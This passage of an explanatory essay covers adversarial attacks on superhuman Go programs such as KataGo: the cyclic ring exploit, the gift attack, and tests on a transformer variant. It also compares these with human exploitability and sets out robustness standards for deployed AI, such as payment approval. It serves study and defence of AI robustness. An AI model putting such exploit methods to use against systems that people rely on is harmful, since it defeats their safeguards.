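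A different claim is that capable systems are exploitable by default, meaning that most of them will have such a flaw unless someone takes special measures. The Go programs are a poor sample for testing this claim because their developers built them in much the same way, so several of them failing together is closer to one observation than to several. The attack by Timbers and colleagues was also much less successful in chess than in Go. The calculation for a rare flaw gives a reason to expect similar trouble elsewhere, since any system that learns from typical cases gets little correction for rare ones. But it does not show how often an opponent can bring about the rare case, and the claim needs evidence from quite different systems, such as language models.

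### Why theorists expected better

Some of the optimism about self-play comes from a theorem about a procedure called fictitious play, in which each player in every round chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that this procedure converges to unexploitable play in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player's average drifts towards playing every move a third of the time.

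Programs like KataGo instead train mainly against the current version of themselves, and the final network plays alone, not as a mixture of all its predecessors. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learned only to beat its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Each version would beat the previous one in every game, so it would easily pass a test like the one used on KataGo's new networks, yet it would have the worst possible exploitability. Tony Wang mentioned in the discussion with Wu that some researchers in multi-agent systems consider this failure of naive self-play "textbook level material".

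Go should be easier in one respect. Both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. In principle, a program could learn the correct result of every final position, then of every position one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board, but it would have to visit every position. If the games in KataGo's main training run averaged 250 moves, they contained about a billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. The network therefore has to generalise from other positions to judge nearly every position, and no convergence theorem guarantees that it will do so correctly.

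More training may not help if the network cannot learn the right general rule. Another participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general. It learns to avoid them in the top left corner, but when the attacker moves to the top right, it learns to avoid them there and forgets how to avoid them in the top left. This cycle could continue forever. It is only a thought experiment, but it combines a limit on what the network can represent with a failure to converge, two explanations that people often treat as rivals.

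The other source of optimism was a theory about games themselves. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the strategies in a typical game of skill form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of non-transitivity among players at that height. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrows towards perfect play. A superhuman program should therefore be in the narrow part, where a stronger player simply beats a weaker one.

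By any ordinary measure, the cyclic adversary is near the bottom of the skill range, yet it beats KataGo, which is near the top. The theory could still hold if KataGo is in the bulge, the middle of the range. That is possible because "superhuman" is measured against people, not perfect play. But even then, the adversary would not be a rival of similar skill with a different style.

The paper's formal definition puts players in the highest layer if an unexploitable mixture of the available players would use them, then removes them and repeats the process for the next layer. Suppose the available players are KataGo with 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary and an amateur who always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo. The unexploitable mixture uses KataGo about 34 percent of the time, the adversary 34 percent and the amateur 32 percent, so all three belong to the same layer. The definition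 still works mathematically, but "height" no longer means what a Go player would call skill.

The experiments behind the theory also covered a limited range of players. For the board games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players by running standard search methods at different settings. Such a sample can show that strong players of the usual kinds rarely form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it is very unlikely to include a player trained specifically to beat one of the others.

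## Whether the exploits are artifacts of Go and its programs

KataGo's losses would matter less outside Go if they came from something specific to this case, such as the scoring rules, the type of neural network or the advantages the researchers had when attacking it. Sceptics have offered several explanations of this kind, some much more convincing than others.

### Scoring rules

Go players had good reason to dismiss the premature-pass exploit, because it depended on how the computer rules treat dead stones. KataGo would have won those games easily under human scoring.

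KataGo had the information it needed to avoid this. Tseng and colleagues describe how its network receives the current game's rules as an input and how its normal training varies the rules. Still, the sceptics are mostly right about this exploit, because a program that passes too early in a game it has won by any ordinary standard has misjudged a convention.

The cyclic attack doesn't depend on the scoring convention. A captured ring leaves the board during play, so any rule set will count the result in much the same way. Pelrine's wins on the public server came under standard human conditions, and KataGo resigned the 100,000-visit game before scoring.

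A later exploit, the gift attack, does involve a rule. Most rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position, so that games can't loop forever. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the repetition rule forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91 percent of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits, but did much less well against larger search budgets. Blaming the rule would be a stretch, because KataGo trained under it, the network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

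### Liberty counting on a ring

A more serious explanation is that KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates every point of the board using only the small block of points around it. Information about a distant stone therefore has to travel from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone and thinks it explains why KataGo misjudges rings.

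A group's safety depends heavily on how many liberties it has. Wu hypothesizes that the network learned to count them by passing running totals along the connected stones. At each stone, it takes the total from one side, adds that stone's liberties and passes the sum to the other side. This works if the group is shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin. On a ring, the totals can keep circulating, and the network counts the same liberties again on each lap.

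To see the error in a small example, suppose 16 black stones form the border of a five-by-five square. Just inside them, eight white stones surround a single empty point. White also occupies all but three of the points along the outside of the ring, so the ring has three liberties. Black can capture the eight white stones by playing on the empty point they surround, but must do so before White fills the ring's last liberty.

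The black stones are numbered clockwise so that 4, 8, 12 and 16 are the corners, and the three liberties are beside stones 2, 7 and 11. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the number it has just received from the stone behind and sends the total to the next stone clockwise. It does the same anticlockwise. Each stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own number of liberties plus the two numbers arriving.

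Stone 16 has no liberties of its own. After eight steps, it has received a total of 2 from stones 1 to 8 and 1 from stones 8 to 15, so its estimate is 3, which is correct. After 16 steps, both totals have gone all the way round and each equals 3, so the estimate is 6. After 32 steps, it is 12.

If a white stone replaces the black corner stone 12, the eight white stones inside are still shut in, because a corner of the ring doesn't touch them. But the remaining black stones now form an open line, so the totals stop at its ends and the estimate settles at the right answer.

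| Steps | Estimate at stone 16, full ring | Estimate at stone 16, one corner replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 32 | 12 | 3 |

The true number is 3 in both positions. A program that made this error would play elsewhere when a ring was three moves from capture, as though there were plenty of time to save it. KataGo does something very similar in the games it loses.

The correct method must record which stones a total has already passed through, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu points out that human programmers make the same mistake. Code that follows connections without recording where it has been is shorter to write, and it works until the connections form a loop. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and because such rings occur constantly in ordinary games.

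There is decent evidence that the closed loop causes the misjudgement. One participant in the online discussion doubted this hypothesis because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported the hypothesis. When Wu edited the misjudged positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside.

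Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places at layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the network in those same places. A difference that appears so late would fit a signal that has to travel a long way, but it doesn't show that those parts of the network count liberties. Wu, who also had no direct confirmation, put the chance that the account is broadly right at more than 70 percent.

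### A program without convolutions

If convolutions caused the flaw, a different kind of network should avoid it. The obvious candidate is a transformer, the design behind language models, because a single layer can relate each part of the input to every other part. Wu didn't know whether a transformer would do better, and he didn't know of anyone who had tried one in Go.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch on its own self-play games, which took the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 processor. They estimated that its rating at 65,536 visits per move was 3,974, about 100 points above the highest any human had reached. It rose to ninth place on a public Go server, and it won two of three games against professionals.

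Researchers then trained the original cyclic adversary further against the new transformer program. It won 78 percent of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The extra training took 409 processor-days, less than the transformer's own training. Before this training, the adversary had already won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, which ordinary playing strength can't explain because the adversary loses to amateurs.

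The team also trained a small convolutional program with similar settings as a control. The adversary that had adapted to the transformer also beat this program, so its attack does not work only on transformers.

The transformer was highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. These results count against one possible defense of Wu's account, that 16 layers are too few to process a large ring on a full-sized board. If that were the problem, the transformer should have done better on small boards.

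Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the flaw, though they may make it worse. The convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower level of play than the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but still got some wrong. A much deeper transformer might do better still. The transformer program had received only a small fraction of KataGo's training, but its vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved.

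The experiment changed only the body of the network. The inputs, output layers, search and self-play training stayed the same, so any of these could contribute to the vulnerability. The result counts against the idea that the shortcut comes only from passing information between neighbours. It doesn't refute Wu's whole proposal, since a transformer might learn its own shortcut for judging groups that also works on nearly everything except rings.

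### Rare positions in the training data

The other part of Wu's explanation was a lack of data. If Wu's estimate of less than 0.1 percent is right, large rings appeared in fewer than about 4,200 games of KataGo's original training run, and they varied in shape and size. A sceptic can reasonably say that any learner does badly on things it has hardly seen, and that more examples would fix the problem.

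The first half of that is probably right. Wu describes two rules that the network could have learned. One counts the distinct empty points next to a group, and the other adds up liberties stone by stone. The first is mathematically neater, but the second is easier to compute, and the two agree on almost every position in self-play. With so little data to separate them, training will tend to settle on whichever is easier to learn.

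The rarity of the relevant training data explains how KataGo's blind spot arose, but that explanation isn't specific to Go. Any system that learns from examples will face cases in which a shortcut and the correct rule agree on nearly all the data. Ordinary tests won't reveal the difference, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data. One participant in the discussion saw the result as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same basic concepts. Liberties are about as clear a concept as Go has, yet KataGo appears to have learned something that matches it almost everywhere but fails under attack.

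Training on more data has also worked less well than the sceptic would expect. The ring positions that KataGo's developers added to its training protected it from the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that used larger, oblong rings and won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A human would see these as the same trick. KataGo seems to have learned only about the particular rings it was shown, so the added data would have to include examples of every important variation. The gift attack, which does not involve rings, also worked against a version that had been training on ring positions for a year.

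Go may be worse than other settings in one respect. A blind spot does harm only if something leads the system into it, and a Go program's opponent places half the stones on the board. Someone who could influence only a small part of a system's input might never produce the rare case that exposes the blind spot.

### What the attacker needed

The researchers had an unchanging target, unlimited queries and a large computing budget. Real attackers often have none of these. A company can limit queries, notice thousands of strange games and update its system after the first few losses. On this view, the experiment shows that a very well-equipped attacker can find a flaw in a target that can't respond, which is unsurprising.

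These advantages all helped the researchers find the exploit, but it can be used without them. The adversary won some games against programs it had never trained on, and Pelrine needed no computer help to beat Leela Zero. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand and found that all three badly misjudged positions with rings.

Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. This has already happened in Go, where people have used the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. The attack worked because FineArt had the same vulnerability as programs that anyone could study.

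The objection still has some force when attackers cannot study a similar system. None of the Go results shows that an attacker could have discovered the ring without good access to at least one program of the same kind, and the adversary itself rarely beat unfamiliar programs.

A more important limitation is that the victim was frozen while the attacker trained, which favoured the attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes far fewer resources than finding a new one, and they suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning. A system that learned from its losses might therefore recover quickly from any single exploit. But a frozen victim is not unrealistic. Most trained systems stay fixed between updates, sometimes for months, and an attacker who already has a working method needs only one such period to use it.

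### Self-play as the cause

Theorists already knew that naive self-play can leave an agent exploitable, so the attack on KataGo may only have confirmed a flaw in that training method and revealed little about systems trained in other ways.

Self-play is a leading candidate for the cause. After the transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues concluded by elimination that the weakness probably lies either in AlphaZero-style training or in deep learning more generally. They suggest that an agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may face little pressure to explore, and may get stuck with a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. Testing the role of self-play directly would require a Go program of similar strength trained without it, and an equally serious attempt to exploit that program.

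Self-play can't fully explain why networks are fragile, though. Wang and colleagues began from the observation that image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Those classifiers learn from labelled pictures, without any self-play. A different training method might remove the failures that self-play produces and still leave a system with other blind spots.

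Better methods for games exist. Counterfactual regret minimization, which has helped programs beat professional poker players, repeatedly shifts a player towards actions that would have done better than the ones it chose. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy approaches unexploitable play. Other methods train a population of agents against one another. Both teams that attacked KataGo name methods of these kinds as promising, but the strong guarantees apply to idealised versions, and idealised self-play has a guarantee too.

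In recent work, the term "self-play" has also come to cover a wider range of behaviour. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large study by Rudolph and colleagues that measured exploitability on standard games with hidden information. In that study, simple learning methods matched or beat specialised ones, provided that the researchers tuned them carefully and added a regularizer, a penalty that keeps an agent from becoming too predictable. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found that if they relaxed this penalty too quickly, their agent improved fast at first but then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

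Given this objection, the attack on KataGo is still strong evidence about programs trained as AlphaZero was, but much weaker evidence about agents trained by methods that aim directly at unexploitable play. People were surprised that the textbook defect persisted, and was still easy to exploit, in a program far stronger than any human.

### Strong agents in other games

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend attacking strong systems in other games. Ordinary matches don't test an agent's worst case, so it matters how researchers tested each program.

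| Game | Program | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero | An attacker trained against it |
| Poker | Several programs | Trained attackers in small games; a search for profitable replies in large ones |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Exploiters trained against it while it was learning; then ranked matches |
| Stratego | DeepNash | Matches against people |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Matches against people and older programs |
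| Generals.io | The agent of Straka and colleagues | Ranked matches against people and older programs |

Timbers and colleagues got weaker results in chess, which is some evidence that Go programs are easier to exploit, though a better attacker might have succeeded there.

Poker has a longer history of such tests. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling published a method that searches for profitable replies to a program's strategy. Wang and colleagues note that it relies on knowledge specific to poker, so it could not be applied directly to Go. Lisý and Bowling used it to show that leading no-limit poker programs were highly exploitable, even though the programs had done well against one another. The same method found no way to profit from DeepStack, a stronger program that came out that year. The poker results therefore support both sides. Programs outside Go also had a gap between average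 and worst-case strength, but DeepStack's better approach seems to have closed at least the part of it that this test could detect.

Straka and colleagues describe how DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained in a "league" that included agents trained to exploit the main ones. This should remove many weaknesses, but a defence that works against the attackers it trained with can still fail against a new one. AlphaStar's Grandmaster level is based on its results against people, so it doesn't show how the program would do against a new exploiter.

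In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which, then tries to capture the enemy flag. Tseng and colleagues suggested that the training method of DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, might find and remove weaknesses like the cyclic one. DeepNash's record doesn't show whether it would. The program won 42 of 50 games on a public website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for flaws that only a program would have. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. DeepMind told Sokota's team that the code no longer works, so researchers can't mount a proper attack on the original program.

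Sokota's team built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, and gave a human a fairer chance to find its weaknesses. Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played it 20 times over three weeks, with a $100 bonus for each win. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, so any weakness found in one game would still be there in the next. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. In a shorter version of Stratego, Niemeijer first played 50 games against the program without search, winning 21 and losing 26. Niemeijer then played 50 games against the full program and did worse, winning 14 and losing 31, despite knowing a good deal about its habits by then.

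This is a better test than ordinary matches because a motivated expert was looking for something to exploit. But KataGo would very probably have passed it too, since its users had missed the ring for years. A person has little chance of finding a flaw of that kind in twenty games, or even a hundred.

An attacker would also have an obvious place to start, the network that Ataraxos uses before each move to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The network learned from the program's own games, so its guesses in effect rely on the opponent arranging and moving pieces as Ataraxos would. They could be badly wrong against an opponent who arranged and moved pieces differently. Sokota and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained the network in a way meant to help with unfamiliar opponents. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship, who presumably had a variety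 of styles. But none of them had practised against it thousands of times, as the cyclic adversary had against KataGo.

Like KataGo, the Generals.io agent learned by plain self-play against its current version. In this online game, two armies spread across a partly hidden map and each tries to capture the other's general. The agent took first place in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. One of the two highest-rated human players played it 256 times and still lost 189 games. Because the agent never changed, that much practice makes a simple, easily noticed weakness less likely.

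All of this evidence still comes from ordinary play. Straka and colleagues expected that averaging the network's parameters over the later part of training would make the agent robust against a wider range of opponents, but they measured the benefit by playing the averaged version against the unaveraged one. That comparison shows that averaging made the agent stronger, but it provides almost no evidence about the worst case. An earlier agent for the same game gives some reason for concern, since its designers reported that one form of self-play had led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

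The missing experiment, an attack on either of the newer agents, would take little money or computing time. Ataraxos cost less than 8,000 dollars to train, and the Generals.io agent took seven days on four graphics processors. If an attack needed the same share of the victim's training as the cyclic attack did, it would cost about 1,100 dollars for Ataraxos and take about a day on the same four processors for the Generals.io agent. Both teams have released their code. A serious attack that failed on either agent would be the best evidence so far that Go programs are unusually fragile, while a successful one would remove most of the remaining support for the claim that the problem is specific to Go.

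## Human experts as the standard of comparison

Intelligent people lose money to fraudsters, and strong chess players fall into prepared opening traps, yet society still relies on human judgement. Perhaps it should tolerate some brittleness in AI systems too. This argument is partly right, since it would be unreasonable to require that a system never fail. But whether it makes KataGo's weaknesses acceptable depends on whether human experts have weaknesses of the same kind.

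### A simulator of Magnus Carlsen

The simulated Magnus Carlsen came up in the online discussion with Wu as an example of what counts as beating someone. Suppose a program replied to every chess position exactly as Carlsen would, and an attacker could train against it for millions of games. Would the attacker find a losing pattern in Carlsen's play too?

Beating the simulator with an ordinary chess program would prove nothing, because such programs already beat every human without studying anyone in particular. Replaying one recorded win would also prove nothing, since even a beginner could win every game that way if the simulator always answered the same moves in the same way. Tony Wang pointed out in the discussion that the Go attack does not rely on repeating specific sequences. A comparable attack on Carlsen would need a pattern that beats him in many different games, even when used by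 a player whom amateurs can beat.

Nobody has such a simulator, so nobody knows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the KataGo attack, acknowledges that humans may have similar flaws that are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. Millions of games would probably reveal something that Carlsen regularly misjudges, but they would be very unlikely to reveal a flaw as crude as the ring, which a near-beginner can defend against.

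Even with such a flaw, the real Carlsen would be much safer than KataGo. At an hour a game and eight hours a day, playing a million games against him would take more than 340 years. Published games are a poor substitute. One participant in the discussion would happily use a computer to look for a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings. Another replied that if Carlsen kept playing the opening, he probably had an answer ready and no reason to reveal it in public. But this protection depends on attackers' limited access to Carlsen, and a good enough simulator of him would remove it.

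Carlsen would also learn from his first strange loss by remembering and analysing it, whereas the simulator, like KataGo, would start every game with the same memory. People can also pass on a defence in words. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell novice Go players how to stop the cyclic attack, whereas KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than a year when it lost to larger rings.

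Human experts such as Magnus Carlsen have no copies, but every copy of a KataGo network has the same weakness, so an attacker can practise on one and then beat the rest. Copies are also poor at checking one another. If three independent reviewers each have a 1 percent chance of missing a fraud and the majority decides, the group will miss it about 0.03 percent of the time. Three identical copies with the same 1 percent chance, given the same documents, would all miss it together, so the group would still miss it 1 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the flaw can raise that rate close to 100 percent. However, developers can apply a successful repair to every copy at once.

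### Images altered to mislead people

Some of the most carefully controlled evidence on human exploitability comes from vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten neural networks at once, then tested whether the alterations also fooled people, because they could not train an attack on the human brain directly. They added a layer to the networks that imitates the blur of the human eye. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures had the same alteration turned upside down.

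People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with an increase in the error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might be asked to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an airplane that had been altered to look like a dog to the networks. They picked the attack's target label more often than chance.

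The alterations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Human vision, which has many feedback connections, may be more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody has built yet, because attacks designed on networks without feedback don't transfer to brains that have it. The second explanation deserves to be taken seriously because something similar happened in Go, where the cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero even though that program has the same flaw as KataGo.

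Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two slightly different versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked, say, more like a cat. With the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256, people in one experiment chose the version that the attack predicted 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A neural network chose it 85.3 percent of the time. That network had not been used to design the images, so the attack was not tailored to it either. The attack still had an advantage against the network, which resembles the networks used for the design far more than a brain does, but better access for attackers can't explain the whole gap.

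Some researchers doubt that these effects are substantial. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance when the experiments controlled for details such as which labels participants could choose from. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by showing the same pair of pictures with different questions. The answers changed with the question, so people weren't just picking the more distorted picture. The effect is probably real, but it only slightly shifts people's choices when they must pick between nearly identical images. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors.

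### Opponents trained on a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) came closer to the Carlsen simulator in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They judged that training an adversary directly on people would take too many trials, so they trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, froze it, and trained the adversary against it. They then tested the adversary on new people.

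In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will earn a reward, and it tries to make the person prefer one target square. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply assign more to the target. The model was built from the choices of 484 people. When 157 other people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70 percent of the time.

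The adversary did this by assigning the target's rewards to trials where the person was likely to choose the target, and using up the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to find them. This strategy was specific to people. When Dezfouli and colleagues used the same adversary against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55.2 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent against an adversary trained for that algorithm.

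This is a weaker failure than KataGo's. Someone who has seen most of the rewards on the left is fairly sensible to choose the left, whereas KataGo can see the whole board when it leaves its ring of stones undefended.

In the second task, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The adversary raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the order of the shapes. The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person could invest up to 20 units with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid at random.

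These participants were online workers who received a base payment of 40 cents and had no particular reason to expect an adversary. They also faced it in only one session, which gave them little chance to learn. But the attackers used a very simple model of human choice, and a better one might have steered people further. The results are therefore a lower bound on how exploitable people are in these tasks, and they provide little evidence about experts.

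### Chess at large odds

Chess can be used to test experts in a field where they have trained for most of their lives. Special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, give "odds", meaning they start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. A player with any of these handicaps should lose to a master.

The first versions used an ordinary network with a setting called Contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, reports that networks trained for specific odds were much stronger. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the training used knight-odds games against a program that emulates strong human play, which is about as close as anyone has come to training against a simulated grandmaster.

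The new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes for each player plus ten seconds a move. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

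The program wins partly by playing moves that would be poor against a perfect opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. But these versions are not adversarial policies like the one used in the Go attack. They play excellent chess, and an amateur who loses to Nakamura can't expect to beat them. The published results also don't separate what the special networks learned about people from what they learned about playing without a knight. Giving the same odds to a grandmaster-strength program that doesn't play like a human would help to separate the two.

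Time pressure accounts for some of the human players' losses, but probably not all. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a 300-dollar prize for the first strong titled player to outscore the program over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. The program scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants, so the organiser allowed a slower pace of three minutes plus one second a move. Its performance then fell by more than 100 rating points. But most of the slower games came after players had practised at the faster pace, so they may have improved partly by learning.

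Even in much longer games, strong players can fail to beat a chess program that starts with a large handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 19 strong players who faced the program, mostly with an extra rook. They played at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. The report concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees that a master will win.

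The games also show how unevenly people learn from defeat, since remembering a loss helps only someone who can work out what went wrong and is strong enough to do better. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, had a losing record on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge but finished with 20 points to 14 and won the prize. A post in the TalkChess thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* describes a player who lost 216 games to the knight-odds version, drew 4 and won 1.

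LeelaKnightOdds does not learn between games, and people take advantage of that. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against it with an opening line about 250 years old. The program's developers wrote in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* that they planned updates so that playing it would not become "a memory test".

### Blunders that a human would avoid

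Tseng and colleagues turn the comparison with people into a formal criterion. A system is human-robust if there is no point at which an observer who knows everything about the situation could consistently get a substantially better outcome by handing some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person's better decisions count only if they are made intentionally and without hindsight.

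The criterion includes an observer because the person would otherwise have to predict the system's failures or outplay it everywhere. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Intentionally" excludes accidental successes, such as when a Go beginner captures stones that are already dead and happens to block an attack. In Go, a substantially better outcome means a win instead of a loss. The criterion applies only to a stated environment, because someone could otherwise invent an opponent that resigns the moment a human takes over.

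KataGo fails this test, and so does every other program that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Amateurs can almost always avoid these losses. Against the cyclic attack, they capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger, and against the gift attack, they don't give the stones away. The fact that people are exploitable too doesn't excuse KataGo, because a program that lost only to tricks that also work on people would pass the test.

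The human standard is harder to apply outside games because some blunders are obvious only to experts. Tseng and colleagues allow for this by varying the person used for comparison, from a layperson to a world champion. Suppose a program that reads X-rays can be made to miss a tumour that most family doctors would miss but most radiologists would find. The program passes if the standard is a family doctor but fails if it is a radiologist. It makes sense to compare the program with whoever would otherwise do the job, so it could be acceptable in a village clinic but not in a cancer hospital.

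A system automatically meets the criterion if no human can do its job. For example, if a program checks chip designs too large for any person to understand, nobody could take over and do better, so the program passes even if an attacker can get any faulty design approved. Tseng and colleagues say that a system that is human-robust in all reasonable environments will not create new vulnerabilities. That is true when the system replaces a person, but a system that does a job no person ever did can create a new vulnerability.

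The criterion also leaves open how much time the person gets. People who see a picture for only 63 milliseconds make mistakes they would not make with more time, and a grandmaster with three minutes loses games they might win with three hours. The fairest rule is to give the person as much time as the task itself allows. A driver has to react within a second or so, but a scan can usually wait a few hours. KataGo's mistake still counts as a failure under a short time limit, because an amateur needs very little time to see that a surrounded ring is in danger.

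### Standards for a deployed system

Suppose a company wants an AI system to approve payments, a job a clerk does now. The system could be as robust as the clerk, as robust as the company's whole approval process, or robust enough that no attack can cause more than a limited loss.

To match the clerk, the system must not approve any fraudulent invoice that a competent clerk would reliably reject. The company could hire people to attack the system, then show clerks the invoices that got through, without telling them which are fraudulent. If the clerks consistently reject the fraudulent ones, the system fails, however good its record on ordinary invoices.

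A clerk rarely works alone. Companies set payment limits, require a second signature for large sums and audit the accounts, so a fraud that fools one person usually still has to get past another check. An AI system as hard to fool as the clerk would leave the company worse off if it also replaced these checks. Matching the company's existing protection means keeping the checks or finding equivalents, and they must fail independently, so a second copy of the same model does not count as a second signature. Adding a human reviewer may help, but the combination of human and AI has weaknesses of its own. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) argues that any analysis of attacks on AI-assisted decisions has to include the people involved, and presents an attack based on timing as an example.

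Under the third standard, from the FAR.AI essay, robustness would count as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard does not compare AI systems with people. It allows attackers to trick a system into giving them 10 percent more in a trade. It even allows them to divert most of a system's resources temporarily, provided that they do no permanent harm and eventually run out of such tricks.

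This standard still applies where no human can judge the system's decisions, but a limit on each loss is not enough. A system that lost a tenth of its remaining money in each trade would have less than 10 percent of its original money after 22 trades. Total losses also grow with the number of copies. If a clerk can approve at most 5,000 dollars at a time and the company notices a fraud after 20 payments, it loses at most 100,000 dollars. If 1,000 copies of an AI system share a flaw and each makes 20 bad payments of that size before anyone notices, the company loses 100 million dollars. To keep the limit at 100,000 dollars, the company would have to count suspicious payments across all the copies and be able to stop every copy at once.

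Individual people don't reliably meet this standard either. The FAR.AI essay points out that some cult members have lost their possessions, liberty and even lives to manipulation. Payment limits, audits and courts do much to keep such losses small, but an AI system that replaces an expert isn't automatically subject to them. KataGo, by contrast, meets the standard easily, since the worst an attacker can do to it is win a game of Go. Its users can reasonably tolerate a flaw that would be unacceptable in a system that approves payments.

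## Whether search and longer reasoning protect against exploits

KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack look like mistakes of quick judgement. A near-beginner who stopped to look at the ring of stones would save it, so KataGo might save it too if it searched for longer. Anyone running an AI system can increase its inference-time compute, the computation it uses when someone runs it, without retraining it. Go programs use this compute to search further ahead, and many language models use it to write out their reasoning before they answer.

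### Why a wrong estimate can survive a long search

A Go program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, because it could follow every line of play to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. It would not need its network's estimates.

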